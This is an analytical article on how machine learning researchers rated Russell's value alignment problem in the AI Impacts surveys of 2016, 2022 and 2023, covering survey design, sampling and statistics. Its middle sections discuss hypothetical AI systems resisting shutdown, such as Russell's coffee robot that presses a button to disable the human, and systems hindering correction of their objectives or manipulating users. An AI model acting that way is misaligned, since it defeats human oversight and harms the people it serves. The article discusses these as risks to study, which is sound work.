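# How machine learning researchers rate the importance and difficulty of the value alignment problem

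## What were researchers asked, and who answered?

In a large survey in October 2023, 54% of the AI researchers who responded said that making advanced AI pursue what people value is a very important problem or among the most important in their field. Fifty-seven percent said it is harder than other problems in AI, but only 31% said working on it today is more valuable than working on other problems.

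The figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the third round of a survey known as ESPAI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022. In most of the questions, respondents forecast when machines will manage particular tasks, when they will outdo people at all of them, and what that would do to humanity. In one short block, AI Impacts instead quotes an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, about why very capable AI might be dangerous, and has respondents rate the problem behind it, the value alignment problem. This is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people value when what they value is hard to specify. The quotation and the three questions after it make up the Russell item.

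Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the project from the start. She and John Salvatier ran the first round with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). The paper on that round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), acknowledges support from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Future of Life Institute and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the 2022 round. The FTX Future Fund had encouraged it and was expected to pay for it, until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which covers only the 2023 round, names Open Philanthropy as the funder. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) covers both 2022 and 2023 and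 also names the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Several of these backers also fund work on the risks of AI, which is a reason to look closely at the wording and at who replied, though it does not make the answers wrong.

### The three questions

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) shows the item as respondents saw it. One line introduces the quotation as Russell's summary of an argument for why highly advanced AI might pose a risk. The quotation is about 170 words long and has two numbered points and a closing paragraph, which ends with the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. The item does not define "highly advanced".

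Respondents then answer three questions, picking one of five options for each. The importance question is "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" The value-today question is how valuable it is to work on the problem today, and the difficulty question is how hard the problem is, both "compared to other problems in AI".

| Importance question | Value-today question | Difficulty question |
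|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem. | Much less valuable | Much easier |
| No, not an important problem. | Less valuable | Easier |
| Yes, a moderately important problem. | As valuable as other problems | As hard as other problems |
| Yes, a very important problem. | More valuable | Harder |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field. | Much more valuable | Much harder |

Below these are two optional text boxes, one for comments on how the respondent interpreted the question and one for the considerations that mattered.

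Every answer option for the questions about difficulty and the value of working on the problem today compares it with other problems in the field. On the importance question, only the last option does. A researcher can therefore consistently call the problem very important and rate work on it today as less valuable than work on most other problems.

The label for the fourth importance option may have changed between rounds. In their table of 2016 results, Grace and colleagues print it as "Yes, an important problem", without the "very" used in 2022 and 2023. If respondents in 2016 saw that label, the option was easier to choose than in the later rounds, and any comparison of it across rounds has to allow for that.

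### Where the item stood, and who saw it

By the time respondents reached the Russell item in 2022, they had already spent a while thinking about very powerful machines. The item is in the sixth of the questionnaire's seven numbered parts, just before the questions about the respondent's own background. The first part is about when AI will reach human level, in one of two senses. "High-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means the same for every occupation. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

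The second part covers an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over research and so speed up progress in AI. In the third, respondents divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The fourth and fifth parts cover the causes of AI progress and the dates at which specific tasks will become feasible. The 2016 round had roughly the same order, with the safety questions second to last. AI Impacts changed the order and flow somewhat for 2023.

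No respondent answered every question. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the question blocks. Grace and colleagues say in their preprint that they sized the groups by how important a question was and how much a larger sample would add. Their diagram of the 2023 survey shows each point where they randomly divided participants between blocks.

Respondents seem to have received either the Russell item or a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it does now. AI Impacts defines this research as work that aims primarily to minimise the risks of AI systems and not to improve their capabilities. In 2023, AI Impacts counted 1,322 answers to the importance question and 1,329 to the question on safety research. The total of 2,651 is about what such a split would produce, since 2,650 people finished the survey.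 The 2022 questionnaire also suggests a split, because both blocks are labelled "6 of 7", just as the two versions of the human-level question, which went to different people, are both labelled "1 of 7".

If so, no individual answered both questions, so nobody can check whether the researchers who rate Russell's problem as very important are the same ones who want more safety research. Readers can still compare the two groups as wholes, and the comparison is fair because researchers were assigned to the groups at random.

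The split also determined how many people answered each question. In 2023, the other two questions of the Russell item received 1,321 answers (on the problem's value today) and 1,274 (on its difficulty), which gives a margin of random error of just under three percentage points either way. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues report 263 answers to the safety-research question in 2022 and 167 in 2016. If those rounds also divided people evenly, the Russell item had around 270 respondents in 2022 and fewer than 200 in 2016, with margins of about six and seven points, so a shift of a few points between rounds can easily be noise.

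### The three samples

In every round, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at leading venues. In 2016 and 2022, these were the two main machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, formerly NIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2023, it added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which brought in a wider range of AI specialties.

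| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | Authors at six venues in 2022 |
| Open for answers | 3 May to 28 June | 12 June to 3 August | 11 to 24 October |
| Contacted | 1,634 | About 4,271 | 18,459 working addresses |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Payment | A financial reward | None reported | $50 |

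The 2022 survey sampled only half of its pool of authors because the team shared the pool with another survey and assigned each author to one or the other at random, according to the results page of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). People who had taken part in 2016, or in a related survey by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, got their old questions again instead of a new random selection, so that AI Impacts could later compare the same individuals' answers over time. Of the 738 people who responded in 2022, 536 (73%) finished the survey, compared with 95% of respondents in 2023.

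Payment probably raised the response rate. AI Impacts began the 2023 round with a small experiment, offering $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen addresses and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, and the team then offered the money to everyone, as a gift card, prepaid card or charitable donation. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes. The University of Bonn's ethics committee approved it, and the team registered its analysis plan in advance.

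A 15% response rate is ordinary for this kind of survey. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26%. Surveys with larger invitation lists had lower rates, and the expected rate for lists above 20,000 was about 10%.

The 2023 survey also added four venues. If researchers who publish there think differently, a change since 2022 might come from the new respondents rather than from researchers changing their minds. Grace and colleagues find that the two sets of respondents had similar opinions, and that 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML. But their published comparison covers forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, not the Russell item, so similarity on these three questions is a plausible assumption.

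### Those who did not answer

Non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not, could distort these results more than random error. If the 85% who did not respond in 2023 were ten percentage points less likely than the respondents to call Russell's problem very important, the true share among all the authors contacted would be 8.5 points below the reported one. Collecting more answers from the same kind of people would not reveal the difference.

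AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they responded. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's content, and the 2023 emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". But recipients in 2023 could easily have learned more, because the emails linked to earlier rounds and named some of the team and their institutions, and the previous surveys had received a good deal of press.

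Both teams also looked up information about people who had not replied. For 2016, Grace and colleagues used public profiles to compare 406 respondents (more than the 352 they count elsewhere in the paper) with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents. The two groups came from similar regions. A smaller share of respondents were women (5.4% against 10.0%), and respondents had spent fewer years in the field (8.6 on average against 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,740 against 4,530). Grace and colleagues call these differences small, but the 40% gap in citations is not, and all three differences are statistically significant by the usual test.

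The 2023 check, with 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, showed a similar pattern. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest gap Grace and colleagues report, and women were 66% as common. So the samples lean towards academics and people with shorter publication records.

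This lean matters only if those groups think differently, and the evidence on that is indirect. Most of the demographic traits showed no significant link with respondents' forecasts for the date or outcome of HLMI. Among all participants, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59% of those with 1,000 or more citations and 48% of those with 20 or more years in their current field. A sample with more long-serving researchers might therefore have looked a little less worried. None of these checks used the Russell item.

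It is harder to rule out that people interested in AI risk were more likely to open the survey. Grace and colleagues argue that people with an ideological stake in the question cannot have made up a large part of the sample, because only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 7.6% about when HLMI would arrive. That seems right for committed enthusiasts, but "a great deal" is the highest of five possible answers, and the next highest, "a lot", is for people who have thought enough to have their own views. 1,113 respondents chose one of these two answers about the social impacts, while 621 said they had thought about them little or very little. Those who had thought more also gave a higher median probability to AI causing human extinction or something comparable, 9% against 5%. How much non-respondents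 had thought about the matter is unknown, because public profiles do not record it.

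## What problem does Russell's argument describe?

The passage that respondents rated is the middle of a comment Russell wrote in November 2014 for Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas. Edge had just published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) compared the belief that machines will surpass and overpower people to a religion. Lanier argued that this belief distracts from harm that is already happening, such as the failure to pay the translators whose work makes translation software possible. Edge's editor, John Brockman, invited replies of up to 500 words. The 18 contributors included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Russell.

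Russell (2014) opens *Of myths and moonshine* with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of drawing power from the atom as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell asks only for a convincing argument that the possibility of AI ending the world is more than infinitesimal, and does not conclude from the story that it will. He concedes that many popular arguments are unconvincing, including those in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil. He credits the better arguments to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, and complains that many of the Edge contributors had ignored them. The passage in the survey is his summary of these arguments.

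### What AI Impacts changed

AI Impacts altered the text in three places. In one, it added "with highly advanced AI" in square brackets after "the primary concern", since the sentence no longer had its context. In another, it replaced a clause about the utility function with an ellipsis. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and a decision-making system tries to make the score as high as possible. Russell's original clause says this function is "presumably, specified by the human designer". Without the clause, respondents aren't told who or what sets the function, which matters to anyone whose own systems have no such hand-written rule.

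Finally, AI Impacts ended the quotation at King Midas, about halfway through Russell's comment. In the next sentence, Russell writes that a highly capable decision-maker "can have an irreversible impact on humanity", especially if it is connected to the world's information, screens and infrastructure. Lanier had argued that the danger lies in hardware that can do harm, such as a cheap killer drone, and that it hardly matters whether a teenager or an algorithm directs it. Russell's sentence suggests that a capable system would already have plenty of such hardware within reach. Without that sentence, the worst outcome the quotation mentions is a "highly undesirable" solution, which could mean a ruined river or the end of humanity. A respondent can therefore agree with all of it and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

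In the rest of the comment, Russell says that AI research has always tried to improve the quality of decisions, whatever the utility function, and should instead aim for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He also says that, for practical reasons, researchers will have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for relatively unintelligent systems that operate around people. Respondents did not see the problem's name or this reason for working on it before highly advanced AI exists, although one of the three questions is about the value of working on it today. The abridged passage they saw also appears in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017).

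### The four claims

The argument begins with competence. In Russell's sense, a system makes high-quality decisions when it chooses actions with high expected utility. For each available action *a*, it takes every possible outcome *o*, multiplies the outcome's score by its probability, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

This sum doesn't involve consciousness, anger or ambition, and a system can maximise *U* very well whether or not *U* is worth maximising. No real machine can do the full calculation. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell explained that perfect rationality would require optimising over the entire future of the universe, and that one practical trick is to look a short way ahead and guess the rest. Decision quality is therefore a matter of degree, and Russell's argument is about what happens as decisions get better.

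The second claim is that the utility function may not match human values, which are "(at best) very difficult to pin down". One objection is that humanity has no single set of values to match. In *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that people's values are not provably aligned with one another's either. This is a good objection to Russell's hope for a proof of alignment, but it weakens his warning less, because an objective that leaves out something almost everyone cares about would fail to match human values however much people disagree on the rest.

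The third claim is that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with its task, whatever that task is. This idea, called instrumental convergence, comes from Omohundro's work on "basic AI drives". According to the LessWrong discussion, Russell's own textbook already mentioned Omohundro in 2009. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, summarises the idea with a chess computer. If the machine's only goal is to win, it threatens anything that stands in the way, including people. As the word "fantasies" in its title indicates, the post is sceptical of this idea.

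Russell's last claim is about side effects. He says that a system optimising something that depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it can influence will "often" push the others to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if people care about one of them. This can happen even if the system does not protect itself or resist anyone. AI Impacts' one-sentence summary of the argument mentions high-quality decisions and imperfectly shared values but omits survival and extreme values.

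### An example with river water

Suppose a system controls 100 units of river water. It sends *w* units to crops and leaves the other 100 − *w* in the river for fish. Its utility function counts only the crops, as 10√*w*. The square root means that each extra unit helps the crops less than the one before. People care about the fish just as much as the crops, so the value to them is 10√*w* + 10√(100 − *w*).

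| Water for crops (w) | System's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.0 | 136.6 |
| 50 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| 75 | 86.6 | 136.6 |
| 90 | 94.9 | 126.5 |
| 99 | 99.5 | 109.5 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

From 25 units to 50, both the system's score and the value to people rise, so an observer would think the system was working well. Beyond 50, the score keeps rising but the value to people falls. The last unit adds only 0.5 to the crops' score and subtracts 10 from the fish's, but the system still takes it because its objective does not include the fish. It ends at *w* = 100, where people get 100 instead of a possible 141.

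If the system were less competent and could not find a way to divert more than 75 units, people would lose about 5 points instead of 41. Russell starts from the quality of decisions because a better optimiser with a flawed objective can leave people worse off.

The harm occurs only if the ignored variable competes with something the objective rewards, a condition Russell's passage does not spell out. Here the crops and the fish need the same water. If the crops drew on a separate underground source, draining the river would not raise the system's score.

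The kind of goal the system has also matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, questions whether Russell's sentence about extreme values is obviously true. The sentence is probably true when a system maximises something and so drives it to unusual levels, but this is less clear when the system only needs to reach a plausible value. If the irrigation system only had to deliver 60 units to the crops, it could stop there, and people would get 140.7, almost the best possible result.

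Such a target is less safe when the system cannot be sure that it has been met. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) describes a robot that receives a reward of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The robot may flood the workplace, because every extra bucket makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full. An irrigation system with unreliable gauges would likewise have a reason to take more than 60 units.

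### The formal version

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when optimizing an incomplete objective must lead to a bad outcome. Both were at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. In their model, the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, and people always prefer more of each one. A constraint *C(s)* ≤ 0 limits which states *s* are possible, and raising any attribute brings the state closer to that limit, so people cannot have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute also has a minimum. A person gives a robot a "proxy" utility function that rises with only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*. The robot then changes the world gradually, without breaking the constraint, until the proxy reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

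Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If some ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. In the water example, *L* is 2, *J* is 1 and the fish end up at their minimum, zero.

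Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this theorem does not by itself show that people end up worse off. If people valued each unit of water left in the river at only 0.1, taking all of it would be best for them too, because even the last unit is worth 0.5 when used on the crops.

The second theorem gives the condition under which people's loss has no limit. For any level of value to people, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push people down to that level or below it, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every level of value, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, which here means that it does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, a big enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns to every attribute ensure this, given a few technical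 conditions. In the water example, people's loss stops at 41 points because the fish cannot have less than no water.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but puts only the first two into the proxy because they are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with any other pair of the four.

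These proofs are about a model and depend heavily on its assumptions: all the attributes compete for the same limited resources, the robot never settles for a good enough result, and nobody changes its objective. Relaxing the assumptions also shows what might help. If the robot can hold every ignored attribute constant, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But the robot would have to protect many things that nobody has listed.

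People could instead keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to steady improvement if the person always chooses the attributes that matter most at that moment, the robot does not waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. With the river at *w* = 25, an extra unit is worth about 1.0 to the crops and about 0.6 to the fish, so a supervisor would tell the robot to favour crops. At *w* = 50 the two values are equal, and the supervisor would switch the robot off. If the person revises the proxy regularly and the robot leaves the ignored attributes unchanged, the world converges on the best possible state.

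Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that revising the robot's objective works only if the robot does not hinder the person's ability to change it. Instrumental convergence implies that a capable system may have a reason to hinder such changes, so the claim about survival bears on whether people could correct the side effects in time.

### Does having a goal give a machine a reason to protect itself?

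In 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Russell and several other researchers replied on Facebook, and the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

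In Russell's toy problem, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the robot always succeeds if it keeps running, and the human will switch it off with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Its best plan is therefore to press the button whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

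Zador asked why attacking people would be the best plan outside the toy problem, since they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. In the calculation, these risks amount to a penalty *c* for pressing the button, so the robot gets 1 − *c* for pressing it and should do so only if *c* is smaller than *p*. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

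I think Russell wins the narrow point.

An ordinary goal can give a system a reason to keep running, without anyone building that reason in. But the toy problem does not show how often disabling people would beat the alternatives in realistic conditions. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, says the participants should have argued about how probable it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a system learns to seek it.

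Most of LeCun's other objections dispute the claim that the objective will be wrong, rather than instrumental convergence. LeCun wrote that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, or to leave themselves no way to add new ones. He argued that laws and education already correct people's objectives, and that machines' objectives should be easier to correct because engineers can modify them directly. Russell answered that the field builds systems with fixed and imperfect objectives all the time. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped maximising time spent in the app, Russell took this as proof that the company had given a powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun saw it as evidence that people notice such mistakes and fix them.

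The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell partly supports both Russell and LeCun. Under its assumptions, a fixed, incomplete objective goes wrong, as Russell says, and regular correction can prevent this, as LeCun says, if it comes fast enough. Russell doubted that correction would always come fast enough, citing fossil-fuel companies, which pursue profit as a fixed objective and have so far outmanoeuvred attempts to restrain them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives another reason to doubt that safeguards are just a matter of competent design. It compares objectives for machines with contracts between people, which always leave something out, and argues that misspecified objectives are a fundamental problem and not merely the result of poor engineering. People cope with gaps in contracts partly by considering what their community regards as wrong, and machines would need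 technical tools to do the same.

LeCun also argued that people could physically attack a dangerous machine or build a specialised one to defeat it. Both are objections to the scale of the harm. AI Impacts had cut the sentence on irreversible impact, so survey respondents did not read about that scale.

The disagreement had narrowed by the end of the exchange. LeCun accepted that designers cannot predict every consequence of an objective and must be able to change it, but he saw little risk that anyone would accidentally build a system that could threaten humanity and could not be corrected. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher who moderated much of the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. Zador agreed that value alignment is important and unsolved, and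 LeCun agreed that designing good objectives is hard. Someone with their views could reject the fear of self-protecting machines and still tell AI Impacts that the problem is important and difficult.

### Which systems does the argument cover?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to the argument's scope because, they say, most machine learning systems do not choose actions in order to change the world. They distinguish "strategic" misalignment, in which a system changes the world during training because doing so raises its reward, from "agnostic" misalignment, in which a system only learns patterns from data and the harm comes later as a side effect of people using it. Their example of agnostic misalignment is Netflix's recommendation system, which learned what viewers liked and may have encouraged binge-watching once it was in use. They compare this with cars and cattle farming, which contribute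 to climate change although nobody intended it. They argue that if the definition of misalignment covered such cases, every technology would count as unsafe and the definition would be useless.

A system that learns from data looks for the rule with the smallest average error on examples from a fixed source, and its answers do not affect which examples come next. A reinforcement learning system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its actions affect what happens next, so it can get more reward by changing its surroundings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that learning from data is not strategic, and conclude that the overwhelming majority of systems in use in 2020 were safe in this sense.

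If they are right, Russell's first claim fails for those systems. A program that only labels photographs during training has no opportunity to drain a river or guard its off switch, but it can still do serious harm later. The dispute is partly about whether to call such harm misalignment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use content recommendation as their main example of misalignment, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the Netflix case outside the alignment problem.

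Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't dismiss the danger either. They warn against training a product on data, releasing it, and then letting it keep improving through reinforcement learning in the real world. In one of their examples, self-driving cars earn rewards for avoiding accidents, keeping close to the speed limit and driving smoothly. Because the designers forgot to reward carrying people, the cars stop, wait for their confused passengers to get out, lock the doors and drive off empty. In another, a chatbot with the goal of making people happy finds that less intelligent people are happier, so it manipulates its users to make them less intelligent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that a strong enough optimiser will find a solution nobody anticipated, however many obvious terms the designers add to the reward. Developers of leading language models now routinely use reinforcement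 learning after training on data, though much of it takes place before release.

A researcher could therefore accept the argument for systems that learn by acting but consider it irrelevant to most machine learning in 2020. Respondents cannot express that distinction in the importance question because they rate the whole passage once. Two people who both answer "moderately important" may have accepted different parts of it.

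## How important do researchers say the problem is, and did their view change?

In October 2023, 86% of the researchers who answered the importance question said Russell's argument points to at least a moderately important problem, up from 70% in 2016 and 82% in 2022. The share who called the problem very important, or among the most important in the field, rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022 and was 54% in 2023.

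| Does the argument point at an important problem? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| **Total: at least moderately important** | 70% | 82% | 86% |
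| **Total: very important or higher** | 39% | 58% | 54% |

The 2016 answers are in the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues. The 2022 and 2023 answers are on AI Impacts' results pages for those years.

In 2023, only 5% of respondents, or about 66 of 1,322, denied that the problem is real, with a margin of random error of roughly one percentage point. Another 9%, or about 119 people, said the problem was not important. The counts imply that nearly everyone who received the question answered it, so the survey can't have missed many sceptics because they skipped it. Respondents who denied the problem outnumbered those who placed it among the field's most important by two to one in 2016, but by 2023 they were outnumbered by more than two to one.

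The share of machine learning researchers who rated the problem important in 2023 was 86%, 54% or 13%, depending on which answers count as "important". AI Impacts used a low threshold when it summarized the 2016 round. It reported "broad support" among researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments, partly because two thirds of them had called Russell's problem at least moderately important. That description was generous, because 31 points of the 70% who said yes came from "moderately important", 30% of respondents said no, and the survey didn't have them rate the argument's premises individually. The description fits 2023 better, when only 14% said no, although three of the five options begin with "yes", which may have raised the total in every round.

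### The rise came before ChatGPT

The increase between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be explained by sampling error. If about 167 people answered the importance question in 2016 and about 270 in 2022, as the counts for the safety-research question suggest, the 19-point rise in the share answering "very important" or higher has a margin of error of nine to ten points. The share choosing the top option rose 16 points, with a margin of about six. The share answering "very important" or higher also rose 15 points from 2016 to 2023, with a margin of about eight, so the conclusion does not depend on the 2022 round.

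The missing "very" in the 2017 paper's table matters little. AI Impacts' results page for 2016 gives the fourth option as "a very important problem", so Grace and colleagues probably shortened the label in the table. If respondents saw the weaker label, the 39% for 2016 would be too high, and the real rise would be larger than 19 points.

Differences of one or two percentage points between survey rounds are not worth interpreting, because the published figures for a single round can differ by that much. Grace and colleagues write that 48% of respondents in 2016 wanted society to give more priority to safety research, but the percentages in their table add up to 47%, and AI Impacts later put the 2016 figure at 49%.

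ChatGPT and the public debate that followed it cannot have caused the rise, because AI Impacts closed the 2022 survey on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released the chatbot. By October 2023, respondents had seen ChatGPT, two widely signed open letters on AI safety and governments' first moves to regulate AI, but the share who rated Russell's problem very important or higher was no larger than in 2022.

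Researchers' forecasts of powerful AI changed at a different time from their ratings of the problem's importance. According to the journal version by Grace and colleagues, respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2061. By 2022 that date had moved only to 2060, although many more respondents thought the problem very important. In 2023 it fell to 2047, while the importance ratings hardly changed on average. If researchers rated the problem's importance mainly by how soon they expected such machines, the forecasts and ratings should have moved together.

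### Fewer answers at both ends in 2023

Grace and colleagues say the 2022 and 2023 answers show the same pattern, and they compare both with 2016. They don't discuss the fall from 21% to 13% in the share of researchers choosing the top option.

Whether random error could produce a fall of this size depends on the standard error of the difference between two proportions, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would create:

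SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.21 and 0.13, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error, because chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

n₂ is 1,322 for 2023, and the best estimate of n₁ for 2022 is about 270. The table also gives results for an n₁ of 150, which is close to the 149 and 162 answers that two questions on human extinction received in 2022, and for an n₁ of 400, which is more than an even split would produce.

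| Answers in 2022 | Standard error | Fall divided by standard error | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.5 points | 2.3 | 1.2 to 14.8 points |
| 270 | 2.6 points | 3.0 | 2.8 to 13.2 points |
| 400 | 2.2 points | 3.6 | 3.6 to 12.4 points |

The fall is statistically significant in all three cases, and would be unless fewer than about 105 people answered in 2022. Rounding does not change this. If 150 people answered and the true shares were 20.5% and 13.5%, the fall would still be just over twice its standard error. The size of the fall is much less certain, and could be from about three to 13 points on the best estimate.

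Answers became less spread out between 2022 and 2023. The share choosing "not an important problem" fell five percentage points, while "moderately important" rose eight and "very important" rose four. A smaller share chose the top option, "among the most important". Scoring the options from 1 for "not a real problem" to 5 for "among the most important" gives an average of 3.03 in 2016, 3.57 in 2022 and 3.48 in 2023. With about 270 answers in 2022, the fall in the average from 2022 to 2023 is only 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The same is true of the four-point fall in "very important" or higher and the four-point rise in "at least moderately important".

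Respondents in 2023 also gave less extreme answers to the question about the long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts put to all respondents. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the average for an extremely good outcome fell from 24% to 23%, while the averages for the three outcomes in between all rose. The median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. Similar shifts on two quite different questions suggest a change in who was answering as much as a change in what they thought of Russell's argument.

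### Could a different sample explain the fall?

The most visible change is the survey's expansion from two venues to six. Grace and colleagues compared NeurIPS and ICML authors with the other 2023 respondents on 38 forecasts, but not on the importance question. For 35 of the forecasts, the dates by which the two groups gave a 50% chance differed by about seven months or less. The largest gap, just over six years, was for the automation of all occupations, which respondents did not expect until the next century.

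The newcomers could explain the whole fall from 21% to 13% only if their views were very different. If the 58% of participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML still chose the top option at the 2022 rate of 21%, they would account for about 12 of the 13 percentage points, and only about 2% of the other participants could have chosen it. A tenfold difference is hard to believe between neighbouring groups of AI researchers who agree so closely on other questions. A smaller difference could still explain part of the fall. For example, the total would also be 13% if 16% of the NeurIPS and ICML authors and 9% of the others chose the top option.

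Another possible cause of the fall is the higher dropout rate in 2022, when 27% of those who started the survey did not finish, compared with 5% in 2023. The Russell item came near the end, so the people who answered it in 2022 were mostly those with the patience for a long series of questions about the future of AI. But even if everyone who dropped out that year had answered and none had chosen the top option, the share choosing it would still have been about 15%. Dropouts can therefore explain only some of the fall.

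Payment may have shifted the results in the same direction. Someone who takes part for $50 needs less interest in the subject than someone who takes part for nothing, and people with little interest in a subject rarely hold extreme views on it. That would explain why a smaller share of respondents chose each end of the scale. AI Impacts offered a reward in 2016 and 2023, but its page on the 2022 round does not mention one. Respondents may still have been paid in 2022. Grace writes in *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods, that the team has experimented over the years with how much to pay.

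A question new to the AI Impacts surveys may also have influenced the 2023 answers to the Russell item. About half of the 2023 respondents, 1,345 people, rated how much concern eleven possible scenarios deserve. The scenarios included deepfakes, rulers using AI to control their populations, and a powerful AI system that causes a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right". Grace describes this as the second question of the survey, so these respondents almost certainly saw it before the Russell item. The list may have primed them to take misaligned goals seriously. It may also have made the problem look like one worry among many, which would make "among the most important problems in the field" harder to choose.

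Anyone with the anonymised dataset could test this. AI Impacts assigned the blocks randomly and independently, so about half of the 1,322 people who rated Russell's problem should have seen the list first. With about 660 people in each group, the test could detect a four-point difference in the share choosing the top option. Grace and colleagues do not report this comparison.

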